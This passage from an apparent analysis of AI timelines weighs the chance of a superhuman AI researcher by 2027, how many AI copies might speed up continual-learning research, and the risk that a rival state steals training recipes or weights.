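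His argument weakens the case for a date in 2027 more than it weakens the case that AI could supply a missing part. Mowshowitz takes a middle position and puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. John Schulman told Patel in September that models could write far more code than a person without making researchers a hundred times more productive, because the models' weaker abilities still slowed the work. In the same discussion, Charlie O'Neill of Baseten, a company that runs AI models for customers, described the opposing view that once an AI is even slightly better than every human researcher, a company can run hundreds of thousands of copies of it.

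Continual learning looks like a good problem for such copies, because they could do all the work inside a data centre. They could train thousands of small networks, test each on new and old skills, and keep the methods that cause the least forgetting. If they succeeded, the component-assembly argument would have been wrong that no discovery was needed, but the need for one would have delayed dangerous systems only briefly. Lifland and colleagues also warn that China could probably steal the training recipe for a superhuman AI researcher and might steal the weights too, so a discovery might not stay within the company that made it. Skills that depend on touch would probably take longer, because an automated researcher would still have to wait for trials on physical robot hands.
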